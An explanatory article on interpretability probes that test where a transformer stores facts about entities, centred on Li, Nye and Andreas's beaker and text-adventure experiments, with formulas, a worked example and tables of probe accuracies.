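# Finding where a transformer stores a fact: probes on the tokens that mention an entity

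## What does it mean to look for a fact at a token?

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads text in short pieces called tokens and usually predicts which token comes next. For each token, the model holds a vector (a list of numbers) that it updates layer by layer. Interpretability researchers study what these vectors contain. One method is to take the vectors at particular tokens, such as the words that name a person or an object, and test whether a simple classifier can read statements about that person or object from them. Researchers do this to find out whether a fact about a thing is stored at the words that mention it or spread across the text.

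The sentences "The chest holds a key. You pick up the key." are shortened from an example in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021). By the end, the key is no longer in the chest, although this isn't stated. A reader infers it, and would be confused if a third sentence had somebody open the chest and take out the key. A model that writes coherent continuations has to derive the same fact somehow. Where it could do so depends on how its vectors are computed.

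### From a sentence to a grid of vectors

The model first splits the text into tokens. Common words usually stay whole, so the example has twelve tokens, counting the full stops. The word "chest" is the second token, and "key" is the fifth and the eleventh. Less common words are split into pieces. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, "beaker" became "be" and "aker", and Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, show the name Pietro Mennea as four tokens, "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". Many names therefore span several tokens, and a researcher has to choose among them.

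A lookup table then turns each token into a starting vector, so both occurrences of "key" start with the same one. Any later difference between their vectors comes from their positions in the text and the words around them.

After that the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP, for multilayer perceptron), and both add something to the vector they receive. In the notation of Geva and colleagues,

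$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the contribution of attention and $m_i^{\ell}$ that of the feed-forward block. Because layers add rather than overwrite, whatever an early layer writes stays in the vector until a later layer cancels it, a point that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, make about what they call the residual stream.

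Each of these vectors is a hidden state, and together they form a grid with one column per token position and one row per layer. Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, would produce 444 hidden states for the twelve tokens of the example, counting the row of starting vectors. One hidden state may hold a few hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a very large one. Reading something from the grid requires choosing which token to read, and the choice affects the result. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) tried to tell correct programs from faulty ones using a model's hidden states, once at the last token and once averaged over the tokens of the response. The method that worked better differed between the two benchmarks.

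### How information gets from one token to another

The vector at position 11, the second "key", initially contains no information about the chest. The feed-forward block transforms the vector at each position separately and adds the result back at the same position, so information about the chest can only reach position 11 through attention.

An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. From every hidden state a head computes a query, a key (no relation to the one in the chest) and a value. It compares the query at position $t$ with the keys of the positions within its reach, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

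$$a_{ti} = \mathrm{softmax}_i\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad o_t = W_O \sum_i a_{ti}\, v_i$$

The output $o_t$ is added to the vector at position $t$. If a head at the second "key" (position 11) puts most of its weight on "chest" (position 2), then part of the information at position 2 is copied to position 11, where higher layers can use it. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the importance of this step with a model that has no layers. It can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but it cannot use any word before the current one.

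Geva and colleagues describe attention as the only module that communicates between positions. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) turned this into a theorem and checked the proof in Lean 4, a proof assistant. If no chain of attention leads from a stretch of tokens to position $t$, the derivative of the hidden state at $t$ with respect to those tokens is zero. The chain may run through intermediate positions, so information from "chest" can reach the final full stop through the second "key".

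The size of an attention weight is a poor guide to how much a token affects the output. Xu and colleagues describe a head that gives a token a weight of about two billionths, yet changing that token flips the output because the new token has a different key and draws attention. They also describe heads that give a token nearly all their weight but pass on nothing from it.

Hybrid models, which are becoming common, are an exception to the rule. They replace some of their attention layers with layers that carry a running state along the text, and these layers also move information between positions. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 69 running-state layers and 24 ordinary attention layers, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, and a recent NVIDIA model has 40 running-state layers and eight attention layers. Xu and colleagues show that in a Mamba-2 type of layer, a token can affect later positions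 even without being read itself, by making the running state decay and so erasing what came before. The models that Li and colleagues and Geva and colleagues studied (BART, T5, GPT-2 and GPT-J) are plain transformers, in which only attention moves information between positions.

### What each token can carry

In an encoder, every position attends to the entire text. In a GPT-style model, a causal mask sets the attention score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight exactly zero. *Transformers with Signatures* (2026) explains that this restriction holds through all the layers, because attention brings in only the current and earlier tokens and the feed-forward block mixes nothing between tokens.

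For the example the two designs give very different limits.

| Position | In an encoder | In a left-to-right model |
|---|---|---|
| "chest" (2) | both sentences, so also that the key has left | "The chest", with no contents |
| first "key" (5) | both sentences | that the chest holds a key |
| "pick" (8) | both sentences | that the chest holds a key and that "you" pick something |
| second "key" (11) | both sentences | that the key has left the chest |
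| last full stop (12) | both sentences | the same |

The gap is widest at "chest". In a left-to-right model, the hidden states there depend on only two tokens, so they would be the same if the chest held snakes. They cannot carry the fact that it holds a key, because "key" comes three tokens later. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) uses the general rule that when two texts begin with the same tokens, their vectors over those tokens are necessarily identical.

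Their remedy is to give the model the text twice. In the second copy, the word "chest" comes after the whole of the first copy and can attend to all of it. Springer and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B with sentences that shared a first half and differed in the second. They took vectors from the repeated first half only, and those vectors were typically more similar when the second halves agreed in meaning than when they did not. So the obstacle lies in the order of the tokens, and a later mention of the same thing escapes it. (One could also change the architecture. *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys* (2025) describes a variant that goes on refreshing the keys of earlier tokens as new ones arrive. In standard models they stay fixed.)

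In one of the tasks Li and colleagues used, a text describes what each of several beakers contains, then gives instructions to pour, mix or drain. They looked for a beaker's final contents at the words describing its initial contents. This can work in BART and T5 because their encoders let early words attend to later ones. The same search would fail in a GPT-style model because its tokens can't attend to later ones.

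The table shows what information can reach each position, but a position need not hold all of it. A left-to-right model might record at the second "key" that the chest has lost its key. It might instead combine the two sentences only when a question about the chest arrives, since the question's tokens can attend to both. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) observes that work specific to the question cannot start earlier, because the model has no way to know which container matters until then.

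### Statements and probes

An experiment needs more precise terms than "fact". An entity is a person, object or place that the text is about, and a mention is a stretch of tokens that refers to it. The example mentions the key twice and the chest once. A proposition is a statement about one or more entities, such as contains(chest, key). Li and colleagues define a proposition as true if it holds in every situation that fits the text so far, false if it holds in none, and undetermined otherwise.

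By this definition, contains(chest, key) is true after the first sentence and false after the second. The proposition empty(chest) is undetermined at the end because the chest may have held other things. If the text had begun "The only thing in the chest is a key", picking up the key would have made empty(chest) true. That opening sentence alone would also have made contains(chest, apple) false, even though it doesn't mention an apple. An entity's state is the set of propositions that are true of it at a given point in the text. A story with two chests also needs a mark of which chest the key belongs to, which researchers call binding.

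A probe is a small classifier that predicts the truth value of a proposition from hidden states. To build one, a researcher runs the model over many short texts, saves the hidden state $h$ at a chosen position in each, and labels it with the correct answer. A linear probe computes one score per label, $Wh + b$, and predicts the label with the highest score. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$, not the language model. The researcher then tests the probe on texts not used in training. A simpler method, one of two that Ribeiro and colleagues compare, subtracts the average hidden state of the negative cases from that of the positive cases and scores a new hidden state by how far it extends along the resulting direction.

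Researchers keep probes this simple so that they read off an answer that is already there and have little power to compute one. A separate rule, called the localizer, determines which positions the probe may read for a given proposition.

### Facts from the text and facts from training

A model could not have learned what is in this particular chest during training. That information comes from the text and is lost when the text is removed. The prompt "Beats Music is owned by", an example from Geva and colleagues, is different because the answer, "Apple", is not in the prompt. The model learned it during training, and it is stored in the model's weights, the fixed numbers that turn one layer's vectors into the next.

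A probe can still give the same result in both cases. Geva and colleagues found that when a model processes the name of an entity it learned about in training, information about that entity builds up in the hidden states at the last token of the name. A probe at that position may well succeed, but it reads a copy retrieved from the weights, where the original remains stored.

"Stored" has two meanings. A fact stored in the weights is available for every text the model reads, and removing it requires changing the model. A fact stored in a hidden state lasts for one run, and replacing that hidden state affects only that run. Li and colleagues studied only new situations described in the text, not background knowledge. The separation is never quite complete, since a model that infers where the key has gone relies on something it learned in training about picking things up, even though it cannot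 have learned in training that this chest had a key in it.

### Local and distributed

The word "distributed" also has an older meaning, which is not the one at issue here. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called a representation local if a network devotes one unit to each entity, and distributed if each entity is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many entities. In a transformer, this distinction applies to the numbers within a single vector. The fact about the key might depend on one of the several thousand numbers at position 11 or on a pattern across all of them. A linear probe works in both cases because it weighs all the numbers in the vector.

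The question about tokens is how many positions carry the fact. A model could spread the fact over every number in the vector at the second "key" and have no trace of it at any other position. Hinton and colleagues described a similar arrangement for the brain, with patterns spread out inside separate modules, as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Below, "local" and "distributed" refer to token positions unless otherwise stated.

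Suppose a researcher trains one probe per position for contains(chest, key). Under local encoding, the probes at one or a few positions do well, and the rest do hardly better than guessing without the model. *Follow the Flow* gives a clear example from a text encoder, within the single word "pelican", which is split into "pe", "lic" and "an". When the encoder's output for chosen tokens is passed to an image generator, with padding in place of the others, only the output for "lic" yields a pelican.

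*Follow the Flow* (2025) uses an intervention rather than a probe, but a probe for "pelican" should show the same pattern.

Distributed encoding can show up in two ways. The model may copy the whole fact to many positions, so many probes on single positions succeed. Or each position may hold only part of the fact, so probes on single positions do poorly while a probe that reads several positions together does well. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) report something close to the second pattern in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*. They had Qwen3-14B write 128 tokens about the scene in an image caption and checked whether captions of similar images led to similar hidden states. Averaging over all the generated tokens did better on this test than using any single token, but averaging over the prompt tokens brought no such gain. They measured similarity between whole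 scenes, so their result does not settle where the model would store a single proposition about a chest.

In a left-to-right model, the causal mask prevents each position from using later tokens. If a probe at "chest" fails to detect that the key is gone, the mask explains the failure, so it is not evidence of local encoding. Success at positions 11 and 12 alone is also weak evidence, because the first ten positions never had access to the complete second sentence. Distinguishing the two hypotheses requires a longer text, with many tokens after the key changes hands.

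## How does a probe test whether a statement can be read from chosen tokens?

To show where a fact is stored, a probe requires labels for which statements are true at each point in the text. Li and colleagues based these labels on dynamic semantics, a branch of linguistics that describes the meaning of a sentence as the change it makes to what a listener knows. In this theory, a situation specifies whether every proposition about every entity is true. A text rarely specifies that much, so it corresponds to the set of all situations consistent with what it has stated so far, called the information state.

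A simple example world has a chest, a key and an apple, and only three propositions: contains(chest, key), contains(chest, apple) and eaten(apple). Their truth values can combine in eight ways, but two are impossible because an eaten apple cannot be in the chest. Before the text begins, the information state contains the other six. The sentence "The only thing in the chest is an old key" removes four of them. In the two that remain, the chest contains the key but not the apple, so the first two propositions are settled. eaten(apple) is true in one and false in the other, so it is undetermined. The next sentence, "You pick up the key", removes neither situation but makes contains(chest, key) false in both.

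Li and colleagues write $I(\phi)$ for the label of proposition $\phi$ in the current information state: T, F or ? for undetermined.

### Beakers and rooms

Nobody lists situations by hand for thousands of texts, so the experiments use two small worlds in which a program can keep track.

The first dataset, Alchemy, contains the beaker texts described earlier. Each text opens with a fixed formula, "the first beaker has 2 green, the second beaker has 2 red", and so on through seven beakers, followed by instructions written by people. The opening describes the full initial state and each instruction has one possible result, so every information state consists of a single situation, in which each proposition is either true or false. The propositions have the form has-2-blue(beaker 3). Li and colleagues kept the original split of 3,657 training texts and 245 test texts.

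The second dataset comes from TextWorld, which generates text adventure games. A transcript describes a room and the objects in it, then alternates between the player's actions and the game's replies. The layout of the rooms is fixed, but the positions of the objects vary from game to game. Li and colleagues collected 4,000 transcripts from 79 worlds for training and 500 from nine other worlds for testing. Its propositions include properties, such as locked(door), and relations, such as in(key, chest).

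Many propositions are undetermined because the player has not been everywhere, which makes the labels harder to produce. The game engine records what is true in the game, but not what a reader of the transcript could know. Li and colleagues therefore trained a separate BART model to list the true and false propositions from the transcript, and marked a proposition as undetermined where that model was not confident enough. A refrigerator can count as being in the kitchen before the player has seen the kitchen, if it was nearly always there in the training games. This criterion is looser than the definition by situations, and it makes the division between "known" and "undetermined" in TextWorld depend on a neural network's output.

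Li and colleagues tested BART-base, with 139 million parameters, and T5-base, with 220 million. Each has an encoder that processes the text and a decoder that generates a continuation. They first fine-tuned the models to generate the next instruction in Alchemy and the next action and reply in TextWorld. The training data included no labels for beakers or doors. They then froze the weights and applied the probe to the encoder's output.

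### Embedder, localizer, classifier

The probe has three parts, and Li and colleagues count a proposition as encoded if together they return the right label:

$$\mathrm{cls}\big(\mathrm{embed}(\phi),\ \mathrm{loc}(\phi, E(x))\big) = I(\phi)$$

Here $x$ is the text and $E(x)$ the encoder's output, one vector per token.

The embedder, embed, turns the proposition into a vector. It rewrites has-2-blue(beaker 3) as "the third beaker has 2 blue", runs that sentence through the same encoder and averages the vectors of its tokens. One classifier can then handle every proposition, because the proposition is part of its input. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) instead trains a separate probe for each proposition. That requires up to 36 probes for a world of five blocks, and none of them can be used for propositions about a sixth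 block.

The probe's accuracy depends heavily on how the proposition is written. Li and colleagues also tried a hand-made code that lists the beaker's number and the amount of each color. With two beakers and the colors green, red and brown, has-3-red(beaker 2) becomes [0, 1, 0, 3, 0]. A small network, trained along with the classifier, turned this code into a vector. For BART, the share of beakers with correctly decoded contents fell from 75.0 to 45.7 percent. A linear map can therefore connect the hidden states to encoded sentences about the beaker much better than to a table of amounts.

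The localizer, loc, averages the vectors at the chosen positions. In Alchemy, these are the words for the beaker's initial contents. In TextWorld, they are all mentions of the entity, or of both entities if the probe tests a relation. Every token counts equally, so an entity that the text mentions often can dominate the average. If "old key" fills six positions and "chest" fills two, the key's tokens contribute three quarters of the average.

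The classifier, cls, compares the two vectors. Alchemy needs only one matrix $W$ and one offset vector $u$, because a beaker has exactly one true description. The probe scores every combination of volume $v$ and color $c$ and keeps the best:

$$(\hat v, \hat c) = \arg\max_{v,c}\ \ \mathrm{embed}\big(\text{has-}v\text{-}c(b)\big) \cdot \big(W\,\mathrm{loc} + u\big)$$

It labels the winner true and all other propositions about that beaker false. This procedure would not work for TextWorld, where a chest can be open and hold a key at the same time. There the probe judges each proposition separately and computes one score per label:

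$$s_k(\phi) = \mathrm{embed}(\phi)^{\top}\, W_k\ \mathrm{loc}(\phi, E(x)) + u_k, \qquad k \in \{T, F, ?\}$$

The classifier returns the label with the highest of the three scores. This form is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each of the two vectors when the other stays fixed. Li and colleagues' slides give the example of a text that mentions "a locked wooden door leading east". The embedder encodes the statement "the door is locked", the localizer fetches the vectors at the door's mention, and the classifier should return T.

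Only $W$ and $u$ are trained. Vectors in both models have 768 numbers, so $W$ has almost 590,000 weights in Alchemy and three times as many in TextWorld. A probe can have this many weights and still be linear, because "linear" restricts only the kind of calculation it can do.

### One beaker by hand

Suppose a text has "the third beaker has 4 blue" in its opening and later "Drain 2 from beaker 3". The correct final label is has-2-blue(beaker 3).

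Each beaker's description takes eight tokens. Counting from zero, beaker $b$ occupies positions $8b-8$ to $8b-1$, so beaker 3 has positions 16 to 23: "the", "third", "be", "aker", "has", "4", "blue" and the comma. None of these tokens is a 2. If the average over them yields "2 blue", the encoder must have used attention to add the effect of draining to these tokens, or the probe's output was a good guess.

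Real vectors are too long to print, so the following ones, with two numbers each, are invented. Let the average over positions 16 to 23 be $(1.0,\ 0.5)$, and let training have produced

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad u = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Then $W\,\mathrm{loc} + u = (1.0,\ 1.5)$. The probe takes the dot product of this vector with the embedding of each candidate sentence.

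| Candidate for beaker 3 | Embedding (invented) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| has 4 blue | (1.2, 0.2) | 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5 |
| has 2 blue | (0.6, 1.0) | 0.6 + 1.5 = 2.1 |
| has 2 red | (−0.8, 1.0) | −0.8 + 1.5 = 0.7 |
| is empty | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 + 1.35 = 1.45 |

"Has 2 blue" scores higher, so the probe is right about this beaker. Without $W$ and $u$ it would have been wrong, because the dot product of the raw average is 1.3 with "has 4 blue" and only 1.1 with "has 2 blue". That might be expected, since the tokens spell out "4 blue". In this made-up case, the final contents are present in the hidden states but are not their most prominent feature, and training $W$ means finding the direction that brings them out.

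### What the probe recovered

Scoring each proposition separately would overstate the probe's accuracy, because a probe that picks the wrong contents for a beaker mislabels only two propositions, the true one and the one it chose, and labels all the other candidates correctly. Li and colleagues therefore use two stricter measures. Entity exact match is the percentage of entities (in TextWorld, also pairs of entities) for which every label is correct. State exact match is the percentage of texts for which every label about every entity is correct.

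Li and colleagues compare the probe with two rules that use no neural network and with three versions of the models that lack some or all of the training. In table cells with two numbers, the first is for BART and the second is for T5. They report only the best result for the models without pretraining.

| | Alchemy, beakers | Alchemy, whole states | TextWorld, entities | TextWorld, whole states |
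|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main probe | 75.0 / 75.5 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 95.2 / 96.9 | 48.7 / 53.8 |
| Pretraining but no fine-tuning | 69.3 / 74.1 | 1.1 / 4.3 | 91.1 / 94.3 | 23.2 / 38.9 |
| Fine-tuning but no pretraining | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| No change: final state = initial state | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| No model: most frequent final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

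The 75 percent score for beakers is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that always predicts no change reaches 62.7 percent. About five beakers in eight end up as they began, and for those the tokens the probe reads already contain the answer. A model with random weights scores about the same as this rule.

In the error analysis, the probe on BART was wrong about 13.3 percent of the beakers whose contents stayed the same and 44.6 percent of those whose contents changed. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the errors come to 25 percent, which matches the table. So the probe found the new contents of 55.4 percent of the changed beakers, while the no-change rule gets all of them wrong by construction. That figure is the better evidence that the encoder's output reflects the instructions. But the probe still failed often, and its error rate rose from 11.3 percent of beakers after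 one instruction to 33.4 percent after four. When it was wrong, it chose "empty" 63 percent of the time and the initial contents otherwise.

Fine-tuning on Alchemy contributed little to the per-beaker scores. T5 lost only 1.4 points without it, while a model with fine-tuning but no pretraining did no better than the no-change rule. The encoder's ability to infer the effect of draining a beaker seems to have come mostly from pretraining on ordinary text.

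The whole-state scores are low mainly because a text counts as correct only if the probe gets all seven beakers right. If a probe gets each beaker right with probability 0.755, independently of the others, it gets all seven right with probability $0.755^7 \approx 0.14$. T5's actual score is 14.3 percent. The same calculation for BART gives 13 percent, but its actual score is 7.6 percent, so its mistakes must be spread over more texts than independent errors would be.

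In TextWorld, the per-entity scores of 95.2 and 96.9 percent need caution, because always naming an entity's most frequent final state already scores 81.8 percent, more than a random network. Accuracy on whole states is more informative here, at 48.7 and 53.8 percent against 1.8 percent for the same rule. Most of the remaining failures involve relations. On BART, the probe mislabeled 11.8 percent of the propositions about which room lies north, south, east or west of another, but only 0.04 percent of those about whether something is open. An open chest is usually described as open in the transcript, whereas the kitchen's position has to be inferred from "go east" and a reply that may come many lines earlier.

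A probe can also score low because it can't extract information that is present. When Li and colleagues trained a whole BART decoder to write out the final state from the encoder's output, it got 53.5 percent of Alchemy states entirely right, compared with 7.55 percent for the linear probe. The same procedure on a random network got none right. Li and colleagues suggest that some of the information is present in a form no linear map can extract. But the decoder could also attend to the whole encoded text, while the linear probe used only the average of eight vectors. The gap may therefore come from the classifier, the localizer or both. A decoder is also powerful enough to compute part of the answer itself.

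This uncertainty matters when the method is used to find out why a model writes nonsense. *Measuring and Manipulating State Representations in Neural Language Models* (Li, 2023) separates two causes of an incoherent sentence. The model may have inferred the wrong state from the text, or it may have inferred the right one and then written a sentence that conflicts with it. The thesis describes a way to tell these errors apart and shows that training on explicit states can correct some errors of inference. In some cases, training on 500 annotated states improved coherence as much as training on 1,000 to 9,000 additional texts.

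### Other choices of tokens

Newer studies mostly keep the classifier simple and differ in which tokens it reads. Choosing certain tokens assumes the answer is in those tokens, and a probe may fail only because that assumption was wrong. Even within Alchemy, the score depends heavily on which words the localizer picks.

Averaging over a span, as Li and colleagues do, is the cautious option when nobody knows which token matters, but it can dilute the signal. If only the color word held the beaker's contents, the other seven vectors would still make up seven eighths of the average. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) points out another problem, which is that the causal mask limits early tokens to part of the input, and the average includes them. Yet averages often do well in practice. In *PoolBench*, Agarwal (2026) compared 19 ways of reducing a passage of several hundred tokens to one vector,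 on three left-to-right models and 17 properties such as academic tone or toxicity. Each score was the probability that a probe ranks a passage with the property above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Plain averaging scored 0.770, the last token 0.764 and an average over named entities only 0.738. The first token scored 0.502 because its vector contains no information about the rest of the passage. The differences at the top are small, and these are properties of whole passages, so the results don't show which token to read for the contents of one beaker.

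For facts about a named person or place, many researchers read the last token of the name. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives the usual reason. A left-to-right model cannot add information about Seattle at "Space", because the name might still turn out to be something other than the Space Needle. Reading the last token of the name misses everything the text adds after it. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025), Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues therefore repeat each sentence, as Springer and colleagues did, and read the last token of the name in the second copy. The result also depends on the layer. In Llama-2 7B, the hidden states for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state are mixed together at layer 0 and clearly separated by layer 8.

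The last token does not always contain the name itself, either. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, gave a model only the hidden state from the last token of a name and a trained vector that prompts it to write the name out. The best models reproduced up to 65 percent of names exactly, compared with 9 percent for arbitrary sequences of three tokens, and they failed more often on rare names than on common ones. Averaging over all tokens of the name raised the success rate, from 33 to 51 percent for the starting vectors, but could lose the order of the tokens, so that "ITALY" came out as "YALIT".

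Morand and colleagues then looked for a fact instead of a spelling. They trained a linear map from a landmark's vector to its country's vector. This time the last token worked better than the average, and with it the map led to the correct country in 74 percent of cases. The best localizer for the same tokens therefore depends on the question, so we can't conclude much from a low score if a study tried only one.

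Some researchers probe only a token that carries the answer. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to detect whether a model's answer to a question was wrong. A model asked for the capital of Connecticut may write "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city..." Earlier studies usually probed the last token of the whole answer or of the question, whereas Orgad and colleagues probed the last token of "Hartford". On trivia questions with Mistral-7B-Instruct, their probe ranked a right answer above a wrong one with probability 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the last generated token and 0.76 at the end of the question. On mathematics problems, the probabilities were 0.92, 0.74 and 0.72, in the same order. With Llama 3 8B, the difference on trivia was smaller, with 0.83 at the answer token and 0.81 at the last generated token.

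To use this localizer, one must first find the answer in the text. Orgad and colleagues had another language model do it, so if that model makes a mistake, the probe reads the wrong word. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) applies the idea to the question, probing the tokens that name the subject ("South Carolina") and the property ("capital"). Probing a single token also leaves its neighbors untested, so if the probe fails there, the fact could be one position further on.

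In planning tasks, the natural group of tokens to probe is an action. Emami and colleagues fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to write plans for stacking blocks, then averaged the hidden states over all tokens of each action, including its brackets. From this average, a separate probe for each proposition predicted whether the proposition would hold after the action. The probe for whether the robot arm is empty was perfect, while those for whether one block is on another did poorly. The choice of tokens may explain this difference. An action that stacks block 1 on block 2 does not mention block 4, so a probe can read what block 4 is standing on from that action's tokens only if the model has carried the fact forward to them. Emami and colleagues instead suggest that probes learn less well from unbalanced labels, since the arm is empty in about half of the cases but any given block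 is rarely on any other given block. Their scores are consistent with both explanations.

A probe can also read the last token before the model answers. Tang and colleagues end their texts with "Box 1 contains the" and probe the final "the". Probes on the other words of the query and on the full stop before it did worse. At the last token, probes for whether an object is in the box named in the query were right nearly 90 percent of the time for objects mentioned in the text, where chance is about 50. Probes for which of the seven boxes held an object stayed below 30 percent, with chance at about 12. The final token is thus a good place to look for what the model needs to predict its next word, but a poor place to look for other information. A study that read only this token would miss whatever the model holds about the other six boxes at earlier positions.

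The end of a text can be a poor place to read even facts about an entity that the text mentions. *NER Retriever* (2025) searches for entities of a given type by comparing vectors. Its search precision was 0.19 with the last token of the entity's name and 0.03 with the marker that ends the sequence. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly criticizes studies that read the full stop to test whether a model represents "Boston is in the US." as true, because they assume that whatever the model computed earlier in the sentence survives until the end. It argues that the probe should find the right position, since nobody knows it in advance.

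*ReLope* (2026) shows one way to do that, for probes that predict whether a model with image input will answer correctly. The probe scores each token by taking the dot product of its hidden state with a trained vector $q$, then uses the scores as weights in an average over all tokens. Because $q$ starts near zero, the weights are nearly equal at first. Training then shifts weight toward the tokens that help the prediction. The language model stays frozen, and the weighting adds only one parameter per hidden-state dimension.

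A learned localizer avoids the risk of looking in the wrong place, but it picks whichever tokens best predict the label, and these may merely correlate with it. To test whether a beaker's contents can be read from the tokens that mention that beaker, a researcher has to choose those tokens beforehand and compare them with others.

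## Is an entity's state found in the words that mention it?

Li and colleagues made this comparison in both Alchemy and TextWorld. They changed only the localizer and kept the propositions, labels and type of classifier the same, so any difference in accuracy should come from the tokens the probe reads. The result was fairly clear in Alchemy, but in TextWorld a probe could predict whether a chest was open almost as well from mentions of another object, such as an old key, as from mentions of the chest.

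### One token at a time

The main Alchemy probe averages the eight tokens of a beaker's opening description. For the new experiment, Li and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of the eight tokens alone. They did the same with the tokens of other beakers' descriptions, at a fixed offset $\Delta$ from the right one, where $\Delta = 1$ means the next beaker. If $j$ is the place of a token in its description, from 0 for "the" to 7 for the comma, the probe for beaker $b$ reads position

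$$8(b+\Delta) - 8 + j$$

For beaker 3, the color word is at position 22. With $\Delta = 1$ and $j = 4$, the probe must still predict the final contents of beaker 3, but it reads position 28, the "has" in "the fourth beaker has 2 red".

In their slides, Li and colleagues list scores for twelve tokens, with one row for BART and one for T5. Each score is the percentage of beakers whose final contents the probe got right. The words below come from the slides' example, and each marks a position in the description.

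| Token | Described beaker | BART | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | right one | 39.4 | 42.1 |
| third | right one | 41.4 | 58.1 |
| be | right one | 42.1 | 42.4 |
| aker | right one | 41.5 | 40.7 |
| has | right one | 58.5 | 64.8 |
| 4 | right one | 68.6 | 66.7 |
| blue | right one | 74.3 | 67.9 |
| , | right one | 64.8 | 63.5 |
| the | next one | 45.1 | 42.1 |
| fourth | next one | 35.0 | 41.9 |
| 2 | next one | 35.7 | 32.4 |
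| red | next one | 34.5 | 32.9 |

Both models score highest at the color word of the right beaker and second highest at the amount. At the amount and color of the next beaker, the scores are between 32.4 and 35.7, and always predicting the most frequent final state gives 32.4 without any model. (That baseline is high because some contents are much more common than others. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022), in *Baked-in State Probing*, count 210 possible states for a beaker in the same setup, so a blind guess would be right less than once in 200 tries.)

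The causal mask lets the word "red" attend to the description of beaker 3 and to the instruction to drain it, so the model could have stored the beaker's contents at that word. The low scores suggest that it didn't, at least not in a form that a linear probe can read. They also suggest that the contents of neighboring beakers are only weakly related, since otherwise a probe could have predicted one from the other.

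Li and colleagues write that probes on the tokens of a wrong beaker barely beat the baseline. This holds for the amount and color words, but less so for the word "the" after the right beaker's comma, where BART reaches 45.1. Some of the information seems to extend into the next few tokens.

That "the" also scores higher than any of the four tokens of "the third beaker", the phrase that names the beaker. For BART, those four score between 39.4 and 42.1. So a beaker's final contents are hard to read from the words that refer to it and much easier to read from the words that gave its initial contents. T5 is a partial exception, scoring 58.1 at "third". If a mention is only the phrase that picks out the beaker, then "local to mentions" is wrong for the Alchemy result, and "local to the description" is closer.

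### How much of this is the initial contents?

Most beakers end up with the contents they started with, so part of the peak at "4" and "blue" may only reflect where the text states those contents.

The rule that assumes no change scores 62.7 percent, and a probe on the averaged description in a random network scores 64.9 percent. In either model, only the probes on the amount and color words exceed both figures. The probe on BART's color word scores 74.3 percent. Unchanged beakers can supply at most 62.7 of those points, so at least 11.6 must come from the 37.3 percent of beakers that changed. This means the probe named the new contents of at least 31 percent of the changed beakers. The same calculation gives at least 14 percent for T5's color word. The scores at "has", "third" and the comma could come from probes that mostly read the initial contents.

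These figures are lower bounds, and the true ones for single tokens could be much higher, because Li and colleagues report separate error rates for changed and unchanged beakers only for the averaged probe on BART.

The averaged probe also roughly indicates how many tokens matter. For BART it scores 75.0, barely above the 74.3 for the color word alone, so the other seven tokens add almost nothing that a linear probe can use. For T5 it scores 75.5, while the best single token reaches only 67.9. Either the words of T5's description hold different parts of the answer, or each holds a noisy copy and averaging removes some of the noise. Either way, T5 spreads the contents over more tokens than BART does, though still within one description.

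The pattern also depends on the training text. Li and colleagues fine-tuned and probed another BART model on artificial Alchemy texts, in which the instructions follow a fixed template rather than being written by people. On this model, the averaged probe got 88.2 percent of beakers and 35.9 percent of whole states right, up from 75.0 and 7.6. Single-token probes did well at many more tokens, including those of "the third beaker", but all of these tokens still belonged to the right description.

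One possible reason is how instructions refer to beakers. People often identify a beaker by its color, as in Toshniwal and colleagues' example, "throw out the orange beaker". To apply this instruction, the model has to match "orange" with the same word in the description, which might lead it to record the change at the color word. In the artificial examples, which have instructions such as "Drain 2 from first beaker", the matching word is "first". Li and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would fit both results.

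### How an early description can carry a later result

The opening descriptions take up positions 0 to 55, and the instructions follow. The vector for "blue" at position 22 can reflect draining described in the later instructions only because early words in an encoder attend to later ones, as Andreas (2024) notes in *Language Models as World Models*, a lecture on these experiments.

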